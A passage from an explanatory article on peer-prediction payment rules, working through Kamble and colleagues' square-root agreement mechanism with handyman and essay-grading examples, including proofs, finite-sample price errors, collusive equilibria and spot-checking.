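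The measure also can't exceed the square root of the number of possible answers. The probabilities A(z) add up to at most 1, and for a fixed total, the sum of their square roots is largest when they are equal. With m answers, the largest possible sum is therefore m × √(1/m) = √m. The measure reaches this limit only when raters always agree and all the answers are equally common. The limit is about 1.414 for a question with two answers and about 2.236 for a rating from one to five stars.

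A high value therefore requires variety as well as accuracy. If every handyman were either always on time or always late, two honest customers would always agree. The measure would then be 1.414 if half the handymen were late, but only 1.265 if one in ten were. If hardly any were late, honest customers would earn little more than customers who always ticked Yes, because the honest answer would nearly always be Yes.

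The difference matters when forming an opinion takes effort. For the student who valued the effort of reading an essay at 10 cents, K had to be above about 63 cents to make honest grading worthwhile when classmates were honest. But if essays follow the same probabilities as the handymen and K is 75 cents, honest graders each earn about 74 cents per essay after subtracting the value of their effort, while graders who all give every essay the same grade without reading it earn 75. Honest grading would be an equilibrium, but everyone would be slightly better off if nobody read anything. K has to be above about 87 cents for honest grading to earn them more. Kamble and colleagues leave it to the platform to compensate raters for effort, which it can do by scaling up the rewards.

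### Why distorting the answers cannot raise pay

Uninformative strategies are the easy case, but there are infinitely many others, in which raters lie about only some signals or lie with some probability. We can show that none of them earns a higher reward than honesty by using the same vectors that we used to prove that honesty is a best reply.

The vector v(y) describes how likely a rater is to see y for each type of task, and its length is the popularity index of y among honest raters. The agreement measure for honest raters is therefore the sum of these lengths over all y.

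Now suppose all raters use a strategy under which a rater who sees y reports z with probability q(z given y). We can define a vector w(z) for each report in the same way as for each signal, with the chance of reporting z in place of the chance of seeing it. A rater can report z after seeing any of the possible answers, so her chance of reporting z for a given type is the sum, over all signals y, of her chance of seeing y times q(z given y). The vector for the report is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors for the signals:

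w(z) = the sum over y of q(z given y) × v(y)

The triangle inequality says that the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. If you walk three kilometres in one direction and then two in another, you end up at most five kilometres from where you started. Writing |v| for the length of v, we get

|w(z)| ≤ the sum over y of q(z given y) × |v(y)|

Next we add up this inequality over all possible reports z. On the right, each |v(y)| is multiplied by q(z given y) for every z, and these probabilities add up to 1 because a rater who saw y has to report something. The right side is therefore the sum of the lengths |v(y)|, which is the agreement measure for honest raters. The left side is the measure for raters who use the shared strategy, so it can't be higher.

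For the kind customers, the vector for No shrinks by half, from 0.355 to 0.178, and the other half is added to the vector for Yes. If the two vectors pointed in the same direction, the vector for Yes would grow by the full 0.178, to 0.937, and total pay would stay the same. But they are 57 degrees apart, so it grows only to 0.870, and being kind reduces the customers' total pay by the difference of 0.067.

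Game theorists call a strategy that mixes up signals in this way a *garbling*, since the report can lose information about the task but can't add any. The proof shows that garbling never raises the agreement measure, though it may leave the measure unchanged if the lost information has nothing to do with the task. In the rain example, customers could report every late visit as dry and earn the same average pay.

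The proof also depends on the square root. If the platform divided by the agreement frequency itself, each answer in use would contribute A(z) × K/A(z), or K, to average pay. With two answers, honest customers and coin-tossers would both earn 2K. If the platform paid a flat amount for each agreement, as output agreement does, each answer would contribute K × A(z), which is K times the square of the vector's length. Joining two vectors can raise the total of the squares even if it lowers the total of the lengths, so customers who always say Yes do well under that scheme.

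In 2016, Kamble and colleagues proved that honesty pays more than random reports that are independent of the signals, which follows from the lower limit of 1. They conjectured that honesty also pays at least as much as every other shared strategy, but wrote that they had "not been able to prove or disprove it". Their 2018 paper proves it by applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to each pair of signals that can lead to the same report, which amounts to proving the triangle inequality for these vectors. The same inequality therefore shows both that Ann can't gain by lying when everyone else is honest and that the customers can't gain by all lying together.

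The same paper extends the result to two raters who distort their signals in different ways, such as one who is kind to late handymen and one who is harsh to punctual ones. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the probability that both report z is at most the product of the lengths of their vectors for z. The square root of this product is at most the average of the two lengths. We can then sum these averages over all reports and apply the triangle inequality to each rater separately, so the total is again no higher than for two honest raters. This doesn't determine what mixed groups earn under the square root rule, because the platform sets a rater's prices by comparing other people's reports, and those people may use different strategies from her and her peer.

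### When raters swap the answers

A shared strategy pays as much as honesty only if the triangle inequality holds with equality, which requires all the vectors in the sum to point in the same direction. If no two answers carry the same information about the task, no two of the vectors v(y) point in the same direction. Raters then earn less than they would by being honest if they give the same report after different signals. To avoid this loss, they must use each report for only one signal. Since there are as many reports as signals, they can do this only by reporting honestly or by consistently relabeling the answers, such as reporting No for every Yes and Yes for every No.

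Swapping pays as much as honesty because the rewards swap too. When everyone swaps, two customers match on Yes only if both saw No, which happens in 12.6% of pairs, so that match pays 2.82. Each customer earns what she would have earned for the same visit if everyone had been honest. Swapping is also a strict equilibrium, because a lone honest customer among swappers is in the same position as a lone liar among honest customers. A question with three answers has six such equilibria, counting honesty, and one with five answers has 120.

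Kamble and colleagues call every member of this family, including honesty, fully informative, and they regard the others as harmless. Swapping loses no information about the handymen. Customers also have no reason to swap, because they would all have to agree on the same relabelling and would earn nothing extra, whereas they can be honest without coordinating. Kong and Schoenebeck's *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* makes a similar exception for a mechanism that works with a single question. Under that mechanism, truth-telling pays strictly more than any other symmetric equilibrium except some permutations that the paper calls "unnatural".

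A firm that believed swapped reports would still dismiss its most punctual handymen, so the swap is harmless only if it is very unlikely or the firm can detect it. Detecting it should be easy. If the firm knows a handyman arrived on time, perhaps because an employee was there, and his customer reports "No," the report is wrong. By checking a few more visits this way, the firm could tell a swap from an occasional mistake.

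Without outside information, no payment rule can guarantee that honest reports earn more than reports that swap "late" and "on time". Suppose a second firm's handymen are late exactly as often as the first firm's are on time. Honest reports at the second firm look just like swapped reports at the first, and vice versa. A rule that pays more for honest reports at the first firm must therefore pay more for swapped reports at the second. If the platform doesn't know which kind of firm it is dealing with, the best it can do is pay the same for both kinds of report.

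### How much a shared lie costs

The triangle inequality shows that garbling lowers the reward, but not by how much. To find the size of the loss, Kamble and colleagues introduce a measure of how uninformative a strategy is, written Ω (omega). It is based on the overlap between what raters report after seeing one signal, y, and what they report after seeing a different signal, y′. To calculate this overlap, we multiply the chance that y leads to a report z by the chance that y′ leads to z, take the square root, and add up the results over all reports z. Ω is the average overlap over all pairs of different signals.

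The overlap between two signals is 0 if they never lead to the same report, and 1 if they lead to the same reports with the same probabilities. Ω is therefore 0 for honesty and for any relabelling, and 1 for always reporting Yes or tossing a coin. The kind customers report Yes with probability 1 after one signal and 0.5 after the other. Only one signal can lead to No, so only Yes contributes to the overlap, and their Ω is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71.

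Compared with honesty, a strategy shared by all raters then costs each of them, per task, at least

K × δ × Ω² × (m − 1) / (2√m)

Here m is again the number of possible answers, and δ is the safety margin for honest reporting, which depends on the two most similar answers. If δ is close to zero, raters can confuse those two answers and lose almost no reward, so no formula that covers all strategies could guarantee a large loss. Ω² reflects how much the strategy confuses the answers. The last factor depends only on m and is 0.35 for two answers and 0.89 for five. However, a longer list usually contains some answers that are more alike, which makes δ smaller.

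For the handymen, δ is 0.121, so with K = 1 the guaranteed loss is 0.043 × Ω². The actual losses are larger.

| What all customers do | Ω² | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report one No in ten as Yes | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Report half of all No signals as Yes | 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| Always report Yes | 1 | 0.043 | 0.114 |

The formula gives a conservative bound because it has to hold for every generating model with the same δ and m. It is mainly useful for working out how raters must be reporting when their pay is close to the honest level. If a shared strategy in the handyman example pays within 0.001 of honesty, Ω² can be at most about 0.023. If the only lies are kind ones, customers report at most about 2.3% of No signals as Yes. When the number of tasks is finite and the platform's prices are slightly wrong, a shared strategy might pay a little more than honesty,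 but the formula implies that if the errors are small, the strategy must be close to honesty or a relabelling.

### Why the prices have to move

This works only if the prices, unlike the plumber's fixed ones, respond to raters' current reports. Suppose the platform calculated its prices from last month's honest reports and fixed them at 1.32 for Yes and 2.82 for No. If all customers then reported No for every handyman, each customer would earn 2.82 per visit, about two and a half times the honest average.

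Output agreement has the same weakness because its reward for agreement never changes. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares honest reporting with an equilibrium in which everyone always reports low quality. Even if forming an opinion takes no effort, output agreement pays every rater more in that equilibrium than under honest reporting, and an early version of the peer truth serum pays at least as much.

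The paper then considers how often a platform that can check some answers itself must do so. If the platform pays for unchecked answers using an early version of the peer truth serum, it needs enough checks to make honesty better for everyone than the alternatives. With the same number of checks or fewer, and without comparing raters at all, it could make honesty each rater's best choice whatever the others do. Paying for agreement therefore saves no checks in this case and may require more, because the checks have to outweigh the reward for colluding.

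If Ann lies alone under the square root rule, she is offered the same reward per match as an honest customer but matches less often. If all the customers agree to report No, they also do so for the other thousand handymen, and the platform uses the reports on those handymen to set Ann's rewards. Agreement on No rises from 12.6% of pairs to 100%, and the reward for a match on No falls from 2.82 to 1.

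## What a large number of tasks contributes

The proofs so far assume that the platform's agreement frequencies equal the true probabilities. A real platform has a limited number of handymen, so its prices are estimates. If the estimates are poor, honesty might not be an equilibrium, or might not pay best.

### What the pooled tasks replace

If the platform already knew how often two customers agree on each answer, it could use the square root rule for a single handyman. It would announce rewards of 1.32 for a match on Yes and 2.82 for a match on No, and honesty would be a best reply for the same reason as before. However, the platform would need to know the probabilities in advance, as in peer prediction, and Lehmann thinks an organiser is unlikely to know them in most real applications. Fixed rewards would also let customers earn 2.82 each by all reporting No. Counting agreements on other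 tasks solves both problems, because the counts supply the missing probabilities and change when customers change how they report.

For ratings from one to five stars, the square root rule requires the platform to estimate only five agreement frequencies. Peer prediction needs a forecast of the peer's rating for each possible report, which means four independent probabilities for each of five reports, or 20 in all. Under the square root rule, the platform also doesn't have to work out how many types of handymen there are or which type a particular handyman is.

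However, the other tasks must be of the same kind. Suppose the platform pools its handymen with an equal number of cleaners, who are each late for 70% of their customers. Two customers of the same cleaner both say No in 49% of pairs and both say Yes in 9%. In the combined pool, agreement on No rises to 31% and agreement on Yes falls to 33%, so the reward for agreeing is 1.80 on No and 1.73 on Yes. A customer whose handyman came late now expects 0.83 from an honest No and 0.94 from a false Yes. Adding more handymen and cleaners in the same proportions would not help, because the platform would estimate the pooled frequencies more accurately when it needs the frequencies for handymen alone.

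The tasks also need to be independent. If a snowstorm delays every handyman in town, the platform can learn little from a thousand visits that day about how often handymen are late on other days. Ann would also infer from her own wait that many other customers waited, so she would expect a lower reward for No. The platform can reduce this problem by pooling visits from many days.

### Many tasks, but not many for each rater

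The platform needs many tasks in total, but each rater needs to do only one. A thousand handymen with two customers each give the platform a thousand pairs to compare, even if none of the 2,000 customers hires a handyman again. This arrangement suits businesses whose customers seldom come back. The mechanisms that Kamble and colleagues regard as the main alternatives either rely on stronger assumptions about the answers or require each rater to do a very large number of tasks.

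The theorems assume that each rater does at most n tasks, where n stays fixed as the total number of tasks, N, grows. The limit is there because the platform leaves out Ann's own tasks when it sets her prices, so if she had rated every handyman, it would have no tasks left to count.

One task per rater is enough because all raters form their signals in the same way. The platform can therefore use the agreement between any two customers of another handyman to estimate how often Ann and her peer would agree. If customers differed in how they judged lateness, the agreement between other customers might be a poor guide to how often Ann and her peer would agree.

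### How accurate the prices are

Two honest customers both answer No in 12.6% of pairs, so with 100 other handymen the platform expects to count about 12.6 such pairs. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is 3.3 pairs, or 26% of the expected count. This relative error falls to 8.3% with 1,000 handymen and 2.6% with 10,000, because multiplying the number of tasks by 100 divides the relative error by 10.

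The error in the price is about half as large, because the price depends on the square root of the frequency. If the frequency is 2% too high, the price is about 1% too low. The typical error in the price of No is therefore about 13% with 100 handymen, 4% with 1,000 and 1.3% with 10,000.

More customers per handyman would also help, but only up to a point. If the platform compared all of a handyman's customers instead of just two, it would learn more precisely how often they agree. Chance would still determine how many of the 100 handymen were Not Punctual, so the error in the frequency of No could not fall below about 10%.

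These errors have a limited effect on honesty because Ann submits her report before she knows the price. Her incentive depends on the expected price, averaged over all the counts the platform might get, so a price that is equally likely to be a little too high or a little too low hardly affects her choice. Even if she could see the prices, honesty would remain her best reply as long as the price of No was between 1.18 and 3.87 times the price of Yes (the correct ratio is 2.14).

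In the handyman example, very few tasks are enough to make honesty the customer's better choice. With ten other handymen and K = 1, the expected price is 1.95 for No and 1.36 for Yes. A customer whose handyman came late then expects 0.89 from an honest No and 0.74 from a false Yes. With five others, there is a 51% chance that no pair agrees on No, which makes the price of No zero. The expected price of No falls to 1.01, and the customer does better by lying.

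### Why rare answers need more tasks

An answer that raters seldom agree on needs many more tasks. Suppose the firm asks whether the handyman damaged anything. One handyman in ten is careless and damages something at one visit in ten, while the others never do. Only one in a thousand pairs of customers with the same handyman would then agree on "damage". With accurate frequencies, a match on "damage" would pay 31.6.

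| Other handymen | Chance that no pair agrees on "damage" | Expected price of "damage" | Expected reward for honestly reporting damage | Average pay if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.991 |
| 560 | 57% | 9.33 | 0.93 | 0.9998 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 17.2 | 1.72 | 1.008 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 33.0 | 3.30 | 1.023 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 31.6 | 3.16 | 1.022 |

A customer who saw damage expects about 0.91 in every row if she reports "no damage" instead. With 100 other handymen, she should hide the damage because the reward for reporting it will probably be zero. With 1,000, honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than the 1 each customer would earn if everyone always reported "no damage".

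With 560 tasks, honesty is an equilibrium but pays slightly less than always reporting "no damage". An honest customer who sees damage expects more from reporting it than from hiding it, but the expected reward for "damage" is low enough to bring everyone's average pay just below 1. So a platform can have enough tasks to make honesty an equilibrium but too few to make it the best-paid one.

The expected price with 10,000 handymen is slightly above its limiting value because underestimating the frequency raises the price more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the platform expects ten agreements on "damage", finding five raises the price by 41%, while finding fifteen lowers it by only 18%. The price changes more steeply at lower frequencies, so the proof that prices converge must treat frequencies near zero separately.

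Kamble and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of many independent results strays far from its expected value. With N other tasks, the chance that an agreement frequency is wrong by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−2Nt²). For an error of 0.05, this limit is 1.3% with 1,000 tasks and less than one in a billion billion with 10,000. If the frequency is nearly right, so is the price.
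2. If the frequency is far from its true value but not zero, at least one pair has agreed, so the frequency is at least 1/N and the price is at most K√N. This highest price grows with N, but the chance of such a large error shrinks much faster, so its contribution to the expected price disappears.
3. If no pair has agreed, the price is zero. Among honest raters, the chance of this also disappears as N grows.

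The argument works only if honest raters agree on every answer reasonably often. The safety margin δ guarantees this because it never exceeds the popularity index of any answer, so the agreement frequency of every answer is at least δ². δ is 0.022 in the damage example and 0.121 for the question about lateness.

### What holds with a finite number of tasks

Kamble and colleagues prove three theorems for a finite number of tasks. In each, if no rater does more than n tasks, there is some threshold above which the result holds.

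- **Honesty is an equilibrium.** Suppose δ is greater than some positive number α. With enough tasks and m possible answers, honesty is a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium and, when the others are honest, beats any uninformative strategy by any chosen amount below α × K × (m − 1). The threshold depends on α, K, m, n and the chosen amount, but on nothing else about the generating model.
- **Honesty pays almost as much as any other symmetric equilibrium, or more.** Suppose δ is greater than zero and all raters know the generating model. Choose any small positive amount ω. With enough tasks, honesty and every consistent relabelling are strict equilibria, and each pays at most ω less than any other symmetric equilibrium.
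- **A shared strategy that pays more than honesty is nearly fully informative.** Suppose again that δ is greater than zero and all raters know the model. Suppose too that raters use only strategies that give each answer either never or with an overall probability of at least η, where η is positive and no larger than δ². With enough tasks, any shared strategy that pays more than honesty has an Ω no greater than ω. Here Ω is the measure of uninformativeness that is 0 for honesty and 1 for always reporting Yes.

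With unlimited tasks, honest reporting pays strictly more than every shared strategy except a relabelling, provided δ is greater than zero. The result for a finite number of tasks is weaker, because the theorem allows another symmetric equilibrium to pay slightly more than honest reporting. The platform can make this possible difference as small as it likes by adding tasks, but the theorem does not guarantee that it disappears at any particular number of tasks.

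Rare answers are again the difficulty, but here the raters' shared strategy makes them rare, rather than their signals. Honest customers agree on No in 12.6% of pairs, but customers could coordinate to report nearly every No as Yes, making agreement on No as rare as they liked. With any number of tasks, some such strategy would make agreement on No too rare for the platform to estimate its frequency accurately.

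Kamble and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that the raters are in equilibrium. Suppose customers who saw No usually report Yes but occasionally report No. If this is an equilibrium, both reports must give Ann the same expected reward, since otherwise she would always choose the better one. She would therefore earn just as much by never reporting No. Her expected reward from that strategy depends only on the reward for agreeing on Yes, which the platform can estimate well. Cauchy-Schwarz and the earlier result about shared strategies then show that she can earn at most slightly more than under honesty.

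This argument fails when the shared strategy is not an equilibrium, because Ann may then prefer one report to the other. The theorem about nearly informative strategies covers such cases, but only by excluding strategies that use an answer very rarely. For the question about lateness, δ² is about 1.5%. If η is set to this value, the theorem covers customers who never report No and customers who report it after at least 1.5% of visits, but not those who report it after one visit in 200. Kamble and colleagues think this restriction is plausible because people tend to use simple strategies and may want their answers to look like the usual mix.

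The excluded strategies probably matter little in practice. A very rare answer can have a high price, but raters seldom earn it. With 1,000 other tasks and K = 1, a direct calculation of expected prices shows that sampling error can raise an answer's contribution to average pay by at most about 0.006, however often raters use that answer. The total gain for two answers is therefore at most about 0.012. In the handyman example, reporting just one No in ten as Yes loses 0.015 compared with honesty, so customers who did this would still earn less than honest ones.

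Once there are enough tasks for honesty to be a strict equilibrium by a clear margin, a shared strategy that is almost honest and pays slightly more than honesty would not be stable. If everyone else were very nearly honest, Ann would do best by being completely honest, and every other rater would have the same incentive.

Kamble and colleagues prove that a threshold number of tasks exists but do not calculate it, and the limits in their proof are very cautious. With the handymen's values of δ, K and m, those limits would guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium only with several billion tasks, whereas the direct calculation above shows that ten other handymen are enough. The proof has to cover every generating model with the same margin, including models with much rarer answers. A platform would do better to simulate its own question with a range of plausible probabilities, paying particular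 attention to the rarest answer it wants to offer.

### What the raters need to know

Raters need to know little about the generating model for honesty to be an equilibrium. The theorem's threshold depends on the model only through α, so the same number of tasks works for every model whose margin exceeds α. If it is common knowledge that the margin exceeds α, meaning that all raters know it, know that the others know it, and so on, then with that many tasks honesty is an equilibrium even if they disagree about everything else in the model. The lecture slides *Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Crowdsourcing Platforms* similarly assume that neither the workers nor the host knows the model, but that all of them know it is "separated", meaning δ is greater than zero, and regard the workers as statistically identical.

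With a finite number of tasks, knowing only that δ is greater than zero is not quite enough. Suppose a customer of a platform with 1,000 other handymen thinks one handyman in a thousand is careless, instead of one in ten. She agrees that δ is positive, but she thinks there is a 99% chance that no pair elsewhere will agree on "damage". If her own handyman broke something, she expects a reward of 0.03 for reporting it and about 0.90 for hiding it. The platform needs her to believe that agreement on "damage" is common enough for the number of tasks it has.

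The two theorems that compare payoffs also assume that the generating model itself is common knowledge. A set of strategies in which raters toss coins or mix reports may be an equilibrium under one model but not under another. If raters believed in different models, they would disagree about which alternatives were equilibria and what their payoffs were.

Lehmann's requirements for the rule include multiple questions and a large enough sample. These apply to the platform as a whole, since a single rater can answer as few as one question. Lehmann also lists common priors, a requirement that applies to the theorems that compare payoffs but not to the theorem that honesty is an equilibrium.

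The difference matters because raters often start with very different beliefs about the question they are asked, as in the public datasets Lehmann points to. Such raters may still agree that honesty earns a higher reward than a shared lie. With many tasks and K = 1, the customer who thinks nine in ten handymen are punctual expects a reward of 1.080 per visit if everyone is honest, and the customer who thinks three in ten are punctual expects 1.087. Both expect exactly 1 if everyone always reports Yes. The inequality that ranks honesty above every other shared strategy holds for any generating model, so each customer can apply it to the model she believes in.

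## Equilibria that still pay more than honesty

The payoff comparisons so far cover symmetric profiles, in which every rater uses the same strategy on every task. If raters treat some tasks differently from others, the square root rule has equilibria that pay more than honesty, no matter how many tasks the platform has.

### Collusion on a single task

Kamble and colleagues (2018) give an example in which all the raters of one task report the answer on which honest raters agree least often, and everyone is honest on every other task.

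Suppose the customers of a handyman, Bob, agree to report No whatever happens. Each earns 2.81 for rating Bob, while an honest customer earns 1.114 on average. The platform sets the reward for agreeing on each answer using reports on the other thousand handymen, whose customers are honest, so the reward for No doesn't fall. Even if Bob's customers agreed on Yes instead, they would each earn 1.32.

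This is an equilibrium. If only one of Bob's customers reported Yes, that customer would match nobody and earn nothing. The customers of other handymen have no reason to change either. Bob's customers add at most one agreement on No to the thousand pairs that determine everyone else's prices, which lowers the price of No by about 0.4%. Honesty remains the best reply for the other handymen's customers as long as the price of No is at least 1.18 times the price of Yes, and it is still more than twice the price of Yes.

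The reward for agreeing on No does fall as collusion spreads. If the customers of one handyman in ten all reported No, agreement on No would rise to 21% of pairs and its reward would drop to 2.16. The colluding customers would still earn almost twice the honest average, and the honest customers of the other handymen would earn 1.07, slightly less than before. Once collusion reached about 22% of handymen, it would stop being an equilibrium, because the reward for No would be so low that the remaining customers with late handymen would do better to report Yes.

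### Different habits in different towns

An equilibrium can pay more than honesty even if no rater changes her strategy. Suppose the firm operates in two towns of equal size, and nobody hires a handyman in both. Customers in the north report honestly, while those in the south always report Yes. If the platform pools the two towns to set its prices, 79% of pairs agree on Yes and 6% agree on No, so a match pays 1.13 on Yes and 3.98 on No.

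Customers in the south earn 1.13 per visit and those in the north earn 1.15 on average, both more than the 1.114 they would earn if everyone were honest. The southern customers make agreement on No rarer, which raises the reward for northern customers who report No. The northern customers sometimes disagree or report No, so agreement on Yes is not universal and its reward is above 1.

No customer in either town gains by changing her strategy alone. In the south, a customer who reported No would match nobody. In the north, a customer whose handyman was on time would gain by falsely reporting No only if the price of No were more than 3.87 times the price of Yes, and here it is 3.53 times. This equilibrium pays only slightly more than honesty, but the firm learns nothing about half of its handymen.

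### Coordinating on a visible feature

Raters can earn even more if they all see some feature of the task that is unrelated to the question. Suppose each handyman has an identity number, and all customers report Yes if the number is even and No if it is odd. Two customers of the same handyman then always agree. Half of all pairs agree on Yes and half on No, so every customer earns 1/√0.5, or about 1.41, on every visit.

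This is a strict equilibrium, because a customer who departs from the rule on any visit fails to match her peer and earns nothing. Its average pay also reaches √2, the upper limit with two answers.

The result is consistent with the proof that garbling never raises pay, because that proof assumes that each report depends only on the rater's signal and perhaps on a private coin toss. The identity number is in effect a second signal, which every customer of the same handyman observes without error. The platform can't tell whether customers are reporting this signal instead of their own experience.

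The feature can divide the tasks unevenly. If customers report No for a share r of the handymen and Yes for the rest, they each earn √r + √(1 − r) on average. This exceeds the honest average in the handyman example when r is between about 1.5% and 98.5%. With a rating from one to five stars, customers could use the last digit of an identity number to divide the tasks into five equal groups, and they would each earn √5, or about 2.24, on average.

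Raters can also base some answers on a feature of the task and answer truthfully otherwise. Kamble and colleagues mention people who label an image "cat" whenever its background is green and otherwise answer truthfully, and say such equilibria "trouble most payment mechanisms in this domain". The table compares a similar arrangement for handymen with the others, for a large number of tasks and K = 1.

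| What customers do | Price of Yes | Price of No | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.32 | 2.81 | 1.114 |
| One town is honest, the other always reports Yes | 1.13 | 3.98 | 1.139 |
| Report No if the identity number ends in 0, otherwise be honest | 1.39 | 2.16 | 1.182 |
| Report Yes for even numbers and No for odd ones | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.414 |

Raising K makes honesty more attractive than always giving the same answer. But raters who use the identity number earn 0.30 × K more than honest ones, so raising K also increases their advantage.

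### Why comparing raters cannot rule this out

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that this problem affects every payment rule, including the square root rule, that relies only on raters' reports and doesn't require advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. The paper calls such a rule universal if it also works for any number of raters from three up.

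In its model, each rater can observe two pieces of information about a task. One is the signal the platform wants, which takes effort to obtain. The other is irrelevant but easy to see, such as an essay's length, formatting or number of grammatical mistakes. Similarly, a restaurant critic could judge the decor without eating the food.

Suppose half of all handymen wear a company cap on 95% of visits and the other half on 50%, and different customers see the cap independently of one another. If all customers reported whether they saw a cap instead of whether the handyman was on time, their reports would have the same statistics as honest ones, so the platform would pay the same. If noticing a cap takes less effort than keeping track of the time, every customer is better off if they all report caps.

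The paper proves its stronger theorem as follows. Under any universal rule, suppose that raters would honestly report some kind of signal, and that an irrelevant feature has the same distribution but takes no effort to observe. Reporting the signal honestly and reporting the feature honestly are then both equilibria with the same pay, but only the first requires effort.

A weaker theorem covers signals that raters can observe without effort. Suppose a rule can elicit two kinds of signals and rewards one more than the other. The platform might want the signal with the lower reward, while the other is an irrelevant feature that raters also see. Honest reporting of the signal the platform wants then can't be the equilibrium with the highest reward. A rule could avoid this only by rewarding both signals equally, and honesty would still not earn strictly more than reporting the irrelevant feature.

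The theorems prove only that each rule fails in some settings. If the only irrelevant feature that raters shared was a mark on one handyman in a thousand, using that mark to choose between Yes and No for every handyman would pay less than honesty under the square root rule. But raters can usually find a better feature. The paper points out that they can turn any written description into an evenly distributed signal by hashing it, that is, using a fixed formula to convert the text into a seemingly random number. More simply, they could use the first letter of the handyman's name.

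A platform could give each rater a different identity number for the same task, but it can't hide everything that two raters both see. Two students who grade the same essay have to receive the same text, so they could use some feature of it to coordinate their answers. They would first have to agree on which feature to use and which answer each value stands for, whereas they can answer honestly just by following the question. Whether people manage to coordinate this way in practice is an empirical question.

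### Checking some answers

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proposes to remedy this by comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. With probability p, the platform checks a rater's report and pays her according to how well it agrees with the evaluator's. Otherwise it pays her a flat amount. Since her pay doesn't depend on other raters, she has no reason to coordinate with them.

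Under the paper's payment rule, a rater earns a fixed sum if her checked report matches the evaluator's, and loses the same sum if her report on one task matches the evaluator's report on a different task. The deduction is there because a rater could otherwise earn a lot by always giving the most common answer. A rater who ignores the essays matches the evaluator equally often in both comparisons, so she expects to earn nothing from the checks.

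An honest rater matches more often when the two reports are about the same essay. If essays follow the same probabilities as the handymen, and the teaching assistant makes errors as often as the students, an honest student matches the assistant 70% of the time on the same essay and 60% of the time on different essays. If each match is worth $10, she earns about $1.01 more per checked essay than a student who doesn't read. She values the effort of reading at 10 cents, so the teacher has to check about 10% of essays to make it worthwhile. In general, the lowest p that is sufficient is the cost of effort divided by the extra amount an honest rater expects to earn from a check.

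If the teacher instead applies the square root rule with K = $1 to the unchecked essays, so that she can also use information from other students, students who base their grades on whether an essay's number is odd or even earn $1.41 for each unchecked essay, while honest students earn $1.11. The teacher must then check just over 30% of the essays for honesty to pay more than this coordination, because the checks also have to make up for the extra $0.30 that coordinating students earn on each unchecked essay.

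The paper finds that rewarding agreement does not reduce the number of checks needed. This result also applies to the square root rule if raters share an evenly distributed feature. The comparison ignores the cost of the rewards because they may not be money. A school may give grades, and a review site may give points or badges.

The comparison also sets a demanding standard for the square root rule, because honesty has to give every rater a higher reward than any other equilibrium. If the teacher only wants honesty to be an equilibrium, the square root rule needs no checks, but students might then settle on a different equilibrium.

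The paper describes another approach, by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, in which students form layers. Teaching assistants check the students in the top layer, who therefore do best to be honest. The platform compares the students in each lower layer with those in the layer above. Once the top students are honest, those in the second layer have to be honest to match them, and so on down. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top students have a strong enough incentive to be honest, but all students need to know which layer they are in.

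These methods require answers that somebody can check. Kamble and colleagues consider checking impractical where answers are subjective or where the platform can't obtain enough of them. A teaching assistant can regrade any essay, but a firm can't observe afterward whether a handyman arrived on time. It would have to send employees along on some future visits or pose as a customer.

### Setting prices from each pair's own reports

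Kamble and colleagues also propose a different way to use the agreement measure, for platforms that can ask each rater to do many tasks. Two raters evaluate the same set of tasks. When they give the same answer on a task, each earns K divided by the square root of the frequency with which they both gave that answer on their other tasks.

This prevents a pair from benefiting from how other people report. Two customers in the south town who always report Yes would always agree, so each would earn 1 per task instead of 1.13. Two raters also don't gain by distorting their answers differently. If one is honest and the other reports half of her No signals as Yes out of kindness, they earn 1.058 each, compared with 1.114 if both are honest.

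With many tasks, the pair's average pay is K times the agreement measure of their reports. The earlier inequality for two raters with different strategies implies that no pair of strategies, the same or different, pays more than when both raters are honest. Honesty is therefore a best reply to honesty.

The result covers raters whose strategies differ from one another, but only if each rater uses a single strategy, based only on her signal, for all her tasks. Without this condition, the pair could still report Yes on even-numbered tasks and No on odd-numbered ones, and each would earn 1.41. They could also pick one task, both report No on it whatever they saw, and earn 2.81 for it, since the platform sets the reward for that task from their honest reports on the others.

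Kamble and colleagues also prove the result only in the limit as the number of tasks per rater grows. The platform estimates each price from the tasks that the two raters share, so 100 shared tasks would leave a typical error of about 13% in the price of No. A worker who labels images can easily do several hundred tasks, but a customer who rates handymen won't hire that many.

### When the platform assigns the tasks

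In the 2023 *Management Science* version, Kamble and colleagues describe honesty under the square root rule as strictly payoff-dominant "across large classes of natural equilibria". Their own paired design from 2018 requires each rater to do very many tasks and commit to one strategy, the same drawbacks they criticise in other mechanisms.

The lecture slides *Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Crowdsourcing Platforms* list a theorem from the later work, for platforms that choose how to assign tasks, under the heading "Strong Truthfulness Over All Equilibria". They mention asymmetric strategies but do not state which strategies the theorem allows.

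A theorem that ranks honesty above every other equilibrium has to exclude strategies that depend on visible features of the tasks, for example by assuming that raters can't tell the tasks apart before they form their signals. Otherwise, raters could choose their answers by whether a task's number is odd or even and earn the maximum whichever tasks the platform gives them. The theorem also has to exclude agreements among all the raters of one task, who can earn the reward that the rarest answer carries under honest reporting.

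But random assignment can break up groups of raters with different habits. Suppose the raters in the two-town example are instead online workers whom the platform assigns to tasks at random. Half are honest and half always report Yes. An honest worker's peer is then equally likely to be honest or to always report Yes.

| | All honest | Separate towns | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of honest raters | 1.114 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
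| Pay of raters who always report Yes | – | 1.13 | 0.99 |

With random assignment, both groups earn less than they would if everyone were honest. Those who always report Yes would each gain by becoming honest, so the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. A platform for image labelling or essay grading can assign tasks randomly, but a restaurant guide can't because its users choose where to eat.

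### How large a group has to be

The equilibria above involve all raters of a task, or all raters on the platform, but even a smaller group might benefit from colluding while everyone else is honest.

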